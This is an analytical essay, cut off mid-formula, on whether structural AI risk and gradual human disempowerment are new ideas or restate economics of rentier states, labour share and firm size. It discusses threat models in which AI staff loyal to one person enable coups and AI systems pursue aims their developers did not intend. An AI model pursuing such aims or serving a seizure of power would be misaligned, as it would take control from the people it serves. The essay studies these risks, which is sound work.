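# Does AI break the assumption that institutions are staffed by humans? A test of the claimed novelty of structural AI risk

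## The repackaging charge and the reply to it

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from the way artificial intelligence changes incentives and institutions. It requires no accident, no malicious user and no system that turns against its makers. Suppose every insurer in a country replaces its claims staff with software because its competitors have done so. Each decision may be lawful and sensible, and the software may do exactly what its owners want, but the country could still end up with fewer wage earners, less payroll tax revenue and a population with less bargaining power. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 essay for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that the usual division of AI dangers into accidents and misuse leaves out such harms.

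Economists and political scientists have long studied incentives and institutions, so a sceptic may fairly ask what the writers on AI add. The strongest answer is that the older theories assume that people do the work in the firms, ministries and armies they describe. Theorists seldom state this human-staffing assumption, and AI could make it false.

### Gradual disempowerment in six claims

The most developed account of a structural risk is gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast it with deliberate misuse and with a sudden takeover by AI systems. They borrow the word "alignment", which AI researchers use for the match between a system's behaviour and what people want from it, and apply it to whole economies and states.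 An aligned economy, in this sense, is one that by and large produces what people want. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two kinds of influence keep them that way. People steer them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
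3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company with economic power can use it to shape regulation, for example, and favourable regulation brings it more economic power.
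6. If several systems drift together, humans could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps the ability to keep themselves alive.

The conference version of the argument, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), describes the possible result as an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence.

What follows depends mostly on the second claim. Explicit alignment is easy to recognise, since elections and purchases are deliberate acts. Kulveit and colleagues use "implicit alignment" for the less visible fact that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. To collect taxes, a government has to pay collectors, keep them reasonably healthy and give them instructions they are willing to carry out. These constraints hold to some extent even where there are no elections.

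The two forms also depend on each other, which is why the third claim covers both. Shoppers' choices influence companies because shoppers have incomes, which for most people are wages. Shoppers who lose their wages also lose the power to reward one company over another, though they keep the legal right to choose. The link is similar but less direct for voters, who may keep the legal right to vote while the government loses its practical reasons to care whether they are educated, content or even cooperative.

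### The charge at its strongest

The repackaging charge is that the case for structural AI risk restates known economics and political science in new words. The charge is about novelty, so someone can make it and still believe the danger is real. They may even think the danger is better supported because it has a long literature behind it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by taxes on its citizens' labour, will have little incentive to represent those citizens. Political scientists have studied states in nearly this position since the 1970s, under the name of rentier states. These governments draw most of their income from a source such as oil, so they can do without taxing the population and have less need to bargain with it. The sociologist Charles Tilly described the reverse case. He argued that European rulers needed money and men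 for their wars and had to bargain with the subjects who could supply them, and that some of the rights citizens now hold grew out of those bargains. If AI profits take the place of oil income, the claim about AI seems to follow without any new theory.

If AI does more of the work, income should shift from workers to the people who own the machines. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analysed that possibility in 2017 with the ordinary tools of economics. This argument about wages has an even older precedent in David Ricardo, who conceded in 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles*, that machinery could injure the labouring class.

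A third parallel concerns public offices, where officials can bend a rule that makes no sense in a particular case or delay enforcing one they think cruel. That discretion is lost if software takes their place. Michael Lipsky made the underlying point in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), arguing that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have so much discretion that their daily decisions in effect become the policy. Anyone who accepts this will already expect that replacing those workers changes the policy.

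Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite the earlier work that their argument resembles, including Tilly, Lipsky, Korinek and Stiglitz, and studies of rentier states. On the critic's view, AI is only a new cause of an effect that scholars already understand. If rulers represent the people they depend on, then rulers who depend on people less will represent them less, whether oil, foreign aid or software has reduced the dependence. The only new claim would then be a forecast of how far and how fast that dependence will fall.

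If that conclusion is right, researchers would do better to start from the record of oil states and mechanised industries than from scenarios about the future. The first remedies to try would be familiar ones, such as competition law, taxes on capital, and legal protection for civil servants. The people best placed to judge them would mostly work outside AI safety.

### Who makes the charge

The charge in this complete form is a reconstruction. Several critics have come close to it, most of them in forum comments, but each stops at a different point in the argument.

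The closest example of the repackaging charge is a comment from the summer of 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It was posted under GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), which describes eight ways humans could permanently lose power even if engineers knew how to build AI systems that always accept being switched off. A commenter with the username Davidmanheim wrote that critics of gradual disempowerment "would make a reasonable point" if they objected that "this isn't a new thing". Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold a great deal of power, he wrote, and so far AI has had little to do with either. He was describing what critics could say, and his complaint is narrower than the repackaging charge because he called only the trend old, and the theory of where it leads could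 still be new.

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others, answered him by disputing the claim about AI, at least for the last couple of years, and for longer if one counts older "information processing and person modelling technologies". But he allowed that gradual disempowerment can be seen either as a continuation of historical trends or as a departure from them, and he placed himself more in the "continuation" camp. He said his co-author David Duvenaud, by contrast, would stress that "things change once humans become redundant". So the two lean different ways on how sharp the break is. The reply to the repackaging charge fits the position Krueger ascribes to Duvenaud, and a reader who sides with Krueger may see less reason to resist the charge.

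In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett observed that groups commonly lose relative power as economies grow. His main example was the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, and he asked whether such a loss has to be bad. He did not accuse anyone of repackaging old ideas, but a critic could use his example to do so. In the academic literature, Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that such scenarios draw on the social sciences "only superficially".

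### The reply in its proponents' words

Kulveit and colleagues make the general version of this reply in their discussion of the state. They point out that humans take part in the work of government "at every level" and that members of the security forces can refuse orders. A ruler who has abolished elections still has to find people to guard the prisons and process the paperwork, and those people have relatives, opinions and things they will refuse to do.

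They also explain why earlier scholars might have paid so little attention to implicit alignment. Its importance is hard to recognise, they write, because we have "never seen its absence". Similarly, someone who studies why some houses burn down and others do not will list wiring and chimneys among the causes but not oxygen, because every house had it. Political scientists compare states that differ in their revenue, constitutions and wars, but people have run all of those states. Human staff could therefore matter a great deal to how states turn out without explaining the differences between them.

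Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the point more bluntly in its account of how a small group could use AI to seize a state. "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," they write. Force requires soldiers, government requires civil servants and economic output requires a workforce, and this spreads power through society without anyone having planned it. "Advanced AI removes this constraint" because leaders could replace these people with systems "singularly loyal to just one person". The claim concerns only systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, which they regarded in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the day. A coup also needs a plotter, so their scenario is closer to misuse than to structural AI risk, but the premise about staff is the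 same in both.

Others have taken up the point. GideonF, whose project mentors included four people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, writes that a dictatorship could last indefinitely once a government no longer had to worry about a hostile army, protests or strikes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough and partly critical reading notes, calls the cultural version of the argument a "great point". On this view, customs and beliefs have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, or the societies that held them would have failed. That limit on culture ends when human labour is no longer needed.

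A proponent can then answer each pairing. The ruler of an oil state may not need his subjects' taxes, but he needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the palace, even if he hires foreigners. Ricardo's machines had human operators, and the labourers they displaced could look for work that no machine yet did. Lipsky described how officials use their discretion in offices staffed by people. According to this reply, each of the older theories covers a partial loss of dependence on people, while AI raises the prospect of a total one.

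### What the reply contains

Two claims are involved here, and they need different evidence. The first is that older theories of firms, bureaucracies and armies assume human staff. Checking it means going back to the arguments and finding the step where the theorist relied on something true of people and perhaps of nothing else. Some arguments may have no such step. Economists often write about a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and may have other aims. If the argument needs only that the agent has its own aims and knows things the principal does not, it may apply to software unchanged, because it never assumed that the agent was human.

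The other claim, that AI makes the assumption false, is empirical. The relevant evidence consists of staffing figures, procurement decisions, laws that reserve certain acts to humans, and the reliability of the AI systems. The assumption can also be partly false. An army that has automated half its posts still has soldiers who can refuse an order, and whether they are enough to stop a coup depends on which posts they hold.

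To defeat the repackaging charge, proponents must also show that something new follows from these two claims, and a person could accept both and still deny that. A conclusion can still hold after one of its premises fails if another argument supports it. Or the result may be a more extreme version of what the older theory already led people to expect. If rulers who need fewer people bargain with them less, then a ruler who needs nobody might not bargain at all, and Tilly's readers could have worked that out without research on AI. To show novelty, proponents would have to name an outcome that a competent user of the older theory would get wrong, and show that the error comes from assuming human staff.

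Do the older theories rely on staff wanting wages, being able to talk to one another, or being able to refuse? When the people are taken out of a particular theory of the firm, the bureaucracy or the army, does its conclusion fail, or does it hold with only the quantities changed? How far have employers, governments and armed forces removed people from the work? Have the proponents derived any prediction from the absence of human staff, or have they carried over what scholars already knew about oil states and coups?

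## What the assumption contains, and how a theory can depend on it

To say that humans staff an institution is to say several things at once. A theorist of firms, bureaucracies or armies may rely on any one of these premises without needing the others:

1. Staff have aims of their own.
2. They belong to the population that the institution governs or sells to.
3. Employers must pay them, and they spend the pay.
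4. They are scarce, and nobody can copy them.
5. They talk to outsiders.
6. They act as many separate minds.

AI staff might lack one of these properties by nature, lack it only because of how someone designed them, or have it. Which of these is true varies by premise.

### Which of the six AI staff would lack

Software can easily have aims that differ from its owner's. A payroll program has no aims, but an AI system trained to complete tasks may come to pursue something its developers did not intend, and no training method guarantees that it will not. AI staff lack the usual human motives, such as hunger, a family to support or the hope of a pension. A theory that needs only agents with their own aims can still apply to them, but one that assumes staff want promotion or a quiet life probably fails.

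AI systems are by nature not members of the population. A system that assesses taxes does not pay them, and one that cuts a school's budget has no child there. As a substitute for membership, developers can train a system to give weight to citizens' interests, but it still will not share the consequences citizens face. Kulveit and colleagues say citizens gained public schooling, as well as the political rights that Tilly wrote about, because states needed them as workers and soldiers.

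AI staff also need no wages. Running them costs money, but that money goes to the owners of the system and to whoever sells the chips and electricity. The same paper puts consumer spending at around 70% of US gross domestic product, and labour's share at around 60% for over a century. Much of what firms pay in wages comes back to them as sales, and that loop weakens if the workers earn nothing. A legislature could in principle let AI systems own property, and Kulveit and colleagues mention systems that might in effect own themselves. Such a system could earn and spend, but it would buy what served its own aims, so its spending would not restore the influence of human shoppers.

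AI systems differ most sharply from human workers in that they can be copied. Training a surgeon takes years and produces one surgeon, while the owner of an AI system can replicate it for the cost of the computing. Chips and electricity stay scarce, so the supply of work is limited by hardware instead of the number of trained workers. This can make comparative advantage less reassuring. Economists use it to explain why less able people still find work. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary hires the secretary anyway, because every hour she spends typing is an hour of lost legal work. But if the lawyer is an AI system, its owner can run a second copy to do the typing. The theorem still holds, but the secretary must charge less than the second copy costs to run, which may be far less than a person can live on.

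Whether AI staff talk to outsiders depends mostly on their design. Human staff can talk to anyone after work, and an employer who wants their silence has to rely on contracts, loyalty or fear. An AI system reaches the outside world through the connections that people give it, at least while its safeguards hold, and an owner could remove nearly all of those connections. A legislature could instead require AI systems in public offices to report unlawful instructions to a court, or to keep complete records for an auditor, whereas a civil servant can't be required to remember everything.

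The last premise, separate minds, is easy to overlook because it concerns the staff as a group. Suppose a hundred clerks are ordered to remove eligible people from a benefits register, and each clerk independently has a 10% chance of refusing. On average ten refuse, and the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. Now suppose a hundred copies of one AI system do the work, and the copies always decide alike. With the same 10% chance of refusal, the average is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that no copy refuses and a 10% chance that all of them do. Both cases are extremes, since clerks take cues from their colleagues, copies may see different files, and a government could buy systems from several developers. AI staff would therefore tend to lack separate minds by default, but designers could restore some of that separation.

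### False assumptions that do no harm

A theory may still be useful after one of its premises has become false. Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" is the classic defence of this position. Critics had objected that economists assume businesses maximise profits when real managers do not, and perhaps cannot, behave that way. Friedman answered that economists should judge a theory by how well its predictions match experience, compared with those of rival theories. He used the example of the law of falling bodies, which physicists state for a vacuum. The law predicts the fall of a cannon ball through air well because the air slows it very little, but it predicts the fall of a feather badly.

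Friedman also argued that firms whose behaviour was far from maximising profit would be unlikely to stay in business for long, whatever their managers were thinking. That argument doesn't depend on the managers being human, since competition could eliminate badly run firms just as well if software ran them.

If Friedman is right, a sceptic can dismiss the complaint about human staff until somebody produces a failed prediction. Friedman also claimed that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Mäki points out in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that this cannot hold as a general rule, since physicists could then improve the law of falling bodies by assuming infinite air pressure. He finds a more moderate position elsewhere in Friedman's essay, where Friedman asks whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose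 at hand".

The philosopher Alan Musgrave traced the trouble to a confusion between different kinds of assumption. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, distinguishes three:

- A negligibility assumption is a claim that some factor has too little effect on the matter in hand to be worth including, like the air around the cannon ball.
- A domain assumption marks out the cases to which a theory applies. Someone who restricts the law of falling bodies to dense, compact objects has given up on feathers.
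- A heuristic assumption simplifies the development of a theory. An economist may first work out how prices form in a country without foreign trade, and add trade afterwards.

The same sentence can serve in any of these roles. "There is no air resistance" is literally false, but a physicist who says it may mean that air resistance is negligible in the case at hand, which can be true. Mäki recommends rephrasing an assumption until the intended claim is clear, and then requiring that claim to be true.

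Human staffing is hard to classify because most theorists never stated it as an assumption. They could not have tested whether it was negligible, because nobody had seen an institution without it. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about implicit alignment. In practice, human staffing has worked as a domain assumption, but it was easy to forget because it excluded no institution on record.

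On this classification, an automated ministry falls outside the domain of a theory about ministries with human staff, so it would not refute that theory. Proponents of gradual disempowerment who call the older theories wrong therefore claim too much. Critics who use the record of oil states to forecast the behaviour of an automated state assume, without saying so, that the effect of human staffing is negligible. That may be correct, but it is a factual claim and needs its own evidence.

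Musgrave also conjectured that, under criticism, a negligibility assumption becomes a domain assumption and then a merely heuristic one without anyone noticing. A defender of the older theories could make the same shift, claiming first that it makes no difference who works in the office, then that the theory was always about offices staffed by humans, and finally that it assumed human officials only to simplify the reasoning. Any of these claims may be reasonable for a given theory, but only the first supports the repackaging charge, because a theory that does not apply to automated institutions cannot already have explained them.

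### What can happen to a theory without human staff

We have to classify each theory separately, because economists and political scientists assume human staff for different purposes. Removing that assumption from a theory can have three results.

In a parameter change, AI only changes the value of a variable that the theory already uses to describe the staff. For example, a theory might hold that employers check work more often when checking is easier. Software that records its every step makes checking easier, and the theory already covers that change.

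In a scope change, the conclusion no longer follows because a premise it depends on has become false. For example, the argument that competing employers will bid up the pay of people with a rare skill fails if any employer can copy a skilled worker in minutes.

A theory is missing a mechanism when the new case depends on something for which the theory has no variable. For example, a theory that explains disobedience by each official's personal loyalty has no variable for a software update that changes every official's conduct overnight.

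Running the derivation with AI staff in it is usually enough to tell the cases apart. If every step goes through once the numbers are updated, the theory's parameters have changed. If a step relies on a statement that is false of AI staff, the scope has changed. In the harder case, every step goes through but the answer is wrong, because something outside the derivation decides the outcome. Mäki's distinction between two ways of being unrealistic helps here. A theory can contain a falsehood, or it can leave things out. Every theory leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only if the missing thing affects the result.

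A parameter change helps the sceptic most, since a competent user of the old theory could have worked out the answer. A scope change helps the proponents less than it may seem, because it removes the support for the old conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. A missing mechanism helps the proponents most, though a critic can still reply that some other old theory includes the variable. Finding a missing mechanism is also not the same as predicting something new, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos took to be the mark of a research programme that is making progress.

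### A market without human traders

Economists have already done this kind of removal with one of their best-known results. In 1962 Vernon Smith had small groups of people trade in a continuous double auction, a market where buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer privately knew what a unit was worth to her, and each seller what it cost him. Prices quickly approached the level that supply and demand theory predicts, and the traders captured nearly all the available gains. An obvious explanation is that people want money and learn fast.

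Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested that explanation by replacing the people with programs that chose their prices at random. Six buyers and six sellers traded one unit at a time, without memory or planning. In one version, the programs could trade at a loss. The other version prevented this with what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint. A buyer drew a random bid between zero and the unit's value to it, and a seller drew a random price between its cost and an upper limit.

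They measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains as a percentage of the largest possible. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9. The best outcome is for the buyers at 10 and 8 to buy from the sellers at 3 and 5, for a total gain of 10. If the buyer at 4 instead buys from the seller at 3, and the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 5, the gains are 1 and 5, for a total of 6. The remaining buyer at 8 and seller at 9 cannot trade without a loss, so efficiency is 60%.

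With the constraint, the random programs reached an efficiency close to 100%, about the same as human traders. Without it they fell short. This is partly because the constraint prevents trades at a loss, and the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first. For example, a buyer that bids uniformly at random between 0 and 10 will outbid one that does so between 0 and 4 in 80% of cases, though neither is designed to win. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of the double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

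On that reading, human traders were a negligible part of the theory. Economists widely repeated the conclusion, and the paper had 569 citations in one major index by April 2021. The strongest later criticism, in Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, is that the constraint belongs to the traders rather than the market's rules. They accept that an auctioneer may stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But Gode and Sunder also required that she never have more money than the unit was worth to her. No market has such a rule, and enforcing it would mean finding out each buyer's value and cash, then confiscating any excess. In effect, the constraint makes traders refuse any deal that leaves them worse off, and the programs without it were inefficient, so the efficiency depends partly on how the traders behave.

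This objection has the same form as the argument about implicit alignment. Economists credited an institution's rules with an effect that came partly from its participants, because the participants' contribution looked like part of the rules. The objection also shows that the market didn't need anything uniquely human from its traders, since a line of code can prevent a trader from taking a loss.

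Gode and Sunder's claim that prices in the constrained markets also converged towards the theoretical level held up less well. Gjerstad and Shachat used the standard deviation to compare how widely prices scattered within a trading period. The median was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for human traders. It was 1.74 for a third kind of trader, a program that estimates from past bids and trades how likely a price is to be accepted and picks the price with the best expected gain. Stable prices thus require some learning, but far less than full strategic reasoning, and a simple program can do it.

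The efficiency finding also depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules, which LiCalzi and colleagues (2011) identified when they replicated the finding in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancels all outstanding bids and offers, so each program draws a new random price. A high-value buyer that bid too low soon gets another chance, but if old bids stand, it can miss out on a trade.

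More intelligence does not always help, either. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports simulations in which smart artificial traders made regulation necessary, and the market became more efficient once rules limited their freedom. In a later summary, in *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022), Shyam Sunder writes that simulations with simple artificial traders show that some important market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

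However these disputes are resolved, the experiment has two limits as evidence for the wider argument about human staff. First, the programs drew their prices independently, so the results are not evidence about traders that act in unison. Second, the experimenters assigned how much the goods were worth to each trader. An efficient market gives goods to whoever values them most and has the money to pay, and economists care about this because the values normally belong to people. If AI systems did much of the buying, the double auction might work as well as ever while serving fewer human wants.

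### Estimates from human institutions

Much of what scholars know about institutions consists of measured relationships, such as how far governments become less responsive as they rely less on taxes. These can mislead about automated institutions even if the theory behind them is sound. Let R be a government's responsiveness to its citizens on a scale from 0 to 100, T the share of its revenue that comes from taxing them, and H the share of its work that people do. A simple version of the relationship is

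R = a + bT + cH + dTH

where a, b, c and d are fixed numbers. The last term allows for the possibility that taxation matters more when the staff are human, perhaps because tax collectors are reluctant to use force on their neighbours.

In every state so far H has been close to 1, so a researcher can estimate only the sums a + c and b + d. Suppose the data give R = 20 + 60T. An oil state that taxes nobody then scores 20, which combines the responsiveness that would remain without human staff (a) with what the staff contribute (c). A critic who expects an automated state living on AI profits to score 20 as well is right only if the staff contribute nothing. If they contribute all 20, the automated state scores 0, and no amount of data on oil states would have let a researcher predict this. Similarly, the 60 may be mostly d, in which case taxing people again would do little to restore their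 influence.

The older theory's logic holds in all these cases as long as b is not negative, because taxing less then never makes a government more responsive. By the three-way test, the result is only a parameter change. But a result of 0 instead of 20 may mean that a government ignores its population entirely instead of treating it harshly. So a sceptic can be right that the theory is old and still have no basis for the forecast.

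Robert Lucas described a related problem in economics in 1976. He argued that relationships measured under one government policy can break down when the policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour to it. Replacing the staff is a more drastic change than altering a policy, since it also changes who adjusts.

The historical record is less uniform than a value of H close to 1 makes it look, because human institutions have sometimes lacked one of the six premises while keeping the rest. Rulers have used foreign troops to police local populations, slave owners ran plantations without paying wages, and intelligence agencies punish staff who disclose secrets. These cases let a historian estimate what a single premise contributes, though enslaved workers are a poor comparison for software because they can run away or revolt.

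Copying staff has no such precedent. The closest approximations to staff who all decide the same way are drill and rulebooks, which still depend on people who can disobey. Evidence on these two premises would have to come from simulations like Gode and Sunder's or from tests on AI systems.

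## Firms without employees

### Production without workers

Production theory is the part of economics where removing the people is easiest, because labour enters it only as a quantity with a price. One common textbook formula is

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital and L is hours of labour. If L falls to zero, so does output. In competitive markets the formula also gives workers 60% of all income, however much capital firms add. Someone who relied on it alone would expect American workers to go on receiving about 60% of income even after AI did most of the work.

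Task models make no such promise. The economist lists the kinds of work an economy needs and asks whether people or machines do each one. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a task model to describe an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. The amount of any one kind of work is

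X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing power, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. If α is infinite, only people can do the work.

Restrepo then assumes that α becomes finite for every kind of work and that total computing power grows without limit. The first assumption is easier to dispute. He argues that enough computing power could make up for a therapist's "human touch", for example through a system that is always available and knows the patient perfectly. But some buyers may want a person to do the work. People still pay to watch humans play chess, although programs have played better for decades.

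How much this matters depends on which work the buyers care about. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or its price rises without limit. His examples include energy production and policing. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, as may be true of hospitality and the arts. Given the two premises, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. His results would therefore still hold if buyers preferred human chess players, but might not if they accepted only human police officers.

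In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck and output approaches

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total computing power, H is all human work, measured by the computing power it would take to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Labour and computing power now add up, whereas in the textbook formula they multiply. Setting H to zero removes every worker and leaves Y = AQ, an economy that grows as fast as its computing power does.

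Workers in this economy are unnecessary but still have jobs, because computing power remains scarce and each worker saves some of it. Suppose replacing all human work would take 100 units of computing power. If the economy has another 100 units, workers earn half of all income. If it has another 9,900, they earn 1%. Their total pay is the same in both cases, so their share falls without any cut in wages. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and of up to 10^54 for all the computers civilisation might eventually build. With that much computing power, labour's share would be practically zero.

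The cap on wages is the cost of running a second copy, as it was for the lawyer's secretary. Restrepo adds a less obvious floor, that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers left to produce things without AI, they would produce as much as they used to earn. In an efficient economy, their leaving can't raise total output, so they must already be contributing, and earning, at least that much.

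The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the breakaway group has to outbid the AI economy for it, and wages may fall below the floor. Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of such resources, and that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but a worker who owns no land may not share in that gain. The floor also applies only to total wages, so pay for a particular skill drops at once when better algorithms suddenly make its last remaining task automatable.

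The claim that economics assumes human staff is false of task models. They already have a parameter for whether a machine can do the work, and AGI changes its value from infinite to finite. AGI does narrow the scope of the textbook formula, since the constant 60% follows only if capital can never do labour's part. Proponents are right to criticise anyone who extrapolates that figure. But economists can correct the mistake with existing tools, as Korinek and Stiglitz did for related questions in 2017, so the repackaging charge holds up well here.

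The model doesn't include a government. Restrepo, who has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI developer Anthropic since May 2025, suggests sharing the gains through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource. Both remedies depend on a state that still acts for people whose work it doesn't need. The gradual disempowerment thesis disputes that such a state would exist, and production theory can't settle the question.

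### Why firms exist and where they stop

Restrepo's model doesn't contain firms either. If doubling every input always doubles output, it makes no difference whether a thousand workers belong to one company or to a hundred. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), Ronald Coase argued that companies exist, even though people could buy each piece of work from one another, because using a market has costs. A bakery that hires a delivery service for each order has to find out the going price, agree terms and deal with failures, so employing a driver and telling him where to go may be cheaper. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

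Nothing in that rule refers to people. Coase noted in a 1937 footnote that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of management. He wrote that if the telephone reduced the first cost more than the second, it would tend to make firms smaller. The same reasoning applies to AI, which changes the costs but not the rule itself.

The rule needs a reason why internal costs rise as a firm grows, or one firm would end up doing everything. The reasons economists gave involved the firm's staff. Coase mentioned that people may prefer running a small business to heading a department in a large one. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, which attributes the rising costs to the loss of control between levels of management. If 90% of an instruction's intended effect survives each level, 59% survives five levels, compared with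 95% if 99% survives each level. If nothing were lost, this particular limit on firm size would disappear.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, list three more human limits. People have finite attention and memory, much of what they know is hard to put into words, and they have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model might avoid all three, because they can hand over their complete working state and pursue a common objective. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, add that most people dislike work, and conclude that the obstacles to unlimited growth "seem *intrinsic* to humans but not to AI".

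That makes the standard explanations of firm size a case of scope change. They derive a limit on firm size from premises that may be false of AI staff. If the premises are false, the derivation fails, but other things could still limit firm size. Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge of local conditions is too scattered for any central planner to collect, and Klein and Wieczorek think this applies to an AI planner too. Limited demand also restricts a firm's growth, and competition authorities may break up a company that has absorbed its rivals.

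A later theory depends on human staff in a different way. Oliver Hart and his co-authors argued from the 1980s onwards that contracts cannot cover every eventuality, so it matters who owns an asset, because the owner decides what happens to it in cases the contract doesn't cover. On this view a firm is a set of assets under common ownership, and the staff are the one part that nobody can own. A restaurant owner who treats her chef badly may lose him, so she has to leave him some of the profit. She could own an AI chef just as she owns the oven, and the theory would then no longer need to account for the chef's bargaining power. If she rents the system, she has to worry instead that the developer will withdraw it or raise the price.

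### Models of firms that AI agents staff

Hadfield and Koh, in a survey with no model or data of its own, identify two ways that AI staff could make firms larger. First, agents generate data as they work, and a firm can train on that data and copy the improvement to every other agent, whereas an experienced employee has to teach colleagues one at a time. Second, a system trained for one field may turn out to be good at another, so a firm could enter many industries at once. They cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling internal costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that operate in almost every industry.

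Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn the argument about size into a formal model. Koh co-wrote all three of these works, so their agreement is not independent support. The model separates competence, which is how well staff do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In the worked example, a firm with m members has output per member of

L × exp(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

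where L is the firm's competence and y is the average coordination of its members. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the friction, which gets worse with size whenever y is below 1. Output per member peaks at a size of

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The best firm size is 6 when y is 0.75, 16.5 when y is 0.9, and 174 when y is 0.99. When y is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member. Competence does not appear in this second formula, so smarter staff make a firm more productive without making it larger.

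The example starts with fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse scores, and two coordinators are poor at both but good at getting others to cooperate. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so a low average in either one pulls it down sharply. A lone coder has a competence of 1.8, and an even mix of coders and writers has 5. An AI system that scored 3 on both tasks would therefore be more competent than any individual in the example but less competent than an evenly mixed team. Tests that compare an AI system with one person at a time can miss this.

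Imas and colleagues then let firms run copies of an AI system at a fixed cost per copy:

- If the AI roughly matches the average person in both respects, AI-only firms have about seven copies each. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and the coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.
- If the AI becomes better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordination, AI firms stay at about seven copies. Coordinators now earn more than specialists, at 0.48 against 0.39.
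- If the AI's coordination passes 1 instead, one giant AI firm supplies the larger of the two markets as that market grows without limit. The specialists survive in a small niche market, and some coordinators lose their jobs because the AI no longer needs their help.

The general version of the last result depends on how output grows with the number of AI copies in a very large firm. If doubling the copies less than doubles output, each firm's market share shrinks towards zero as the market grows. If it more than doubles output, almost all production ends up in firms about as large as the market. Such a firm may then use fewer and fewer copies, because each one produces more and demand is limited.

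The model also includes two ways for people to lose their jobs. The human share can fall gradually in firms that mix people and AI, or AI-only competitors can undercut separate human-staffed firms all at once. In one simulation, all twelve specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, and then none do. Employment figures would give little warning of this, since a small improvement can trigger the collapse.

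The limited evidence available puts current systems well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Ord (2026) which imply that doubling the number of AI agents raises output by only about 39% to 60%. They add that this probably understates the value of such teams, because it ignores how much faster they finish. They also cite a finding that start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than other start-ups of the same age, which fits their prediction that better task skills will first make firms smaller. But founders who build a company around AI may differ from other founders in other ways, and these companies still have human staff. There are no data on the giant AI firm, which Imas and colleagues present as a scenario, not a forecast. They also list things that could prevent it, such as regulation and limited computing capacity.

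Klein and Wieczorek expect a different structure, which they call the headless firm. A user states a goal to one interface, a thin layer of shared technical standards passes the work on, and many small specialist agents compete to do it. Their model concerns the cost of connecting and checking these agents. If 100 services each need a custom link to every other one, someone has to maintain 4,950 links. If all of them use a common standard, 100 are enough. What remains is mostly the cost of checking the results, which for a task involving k services is

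b × k^γ + d × q × k²

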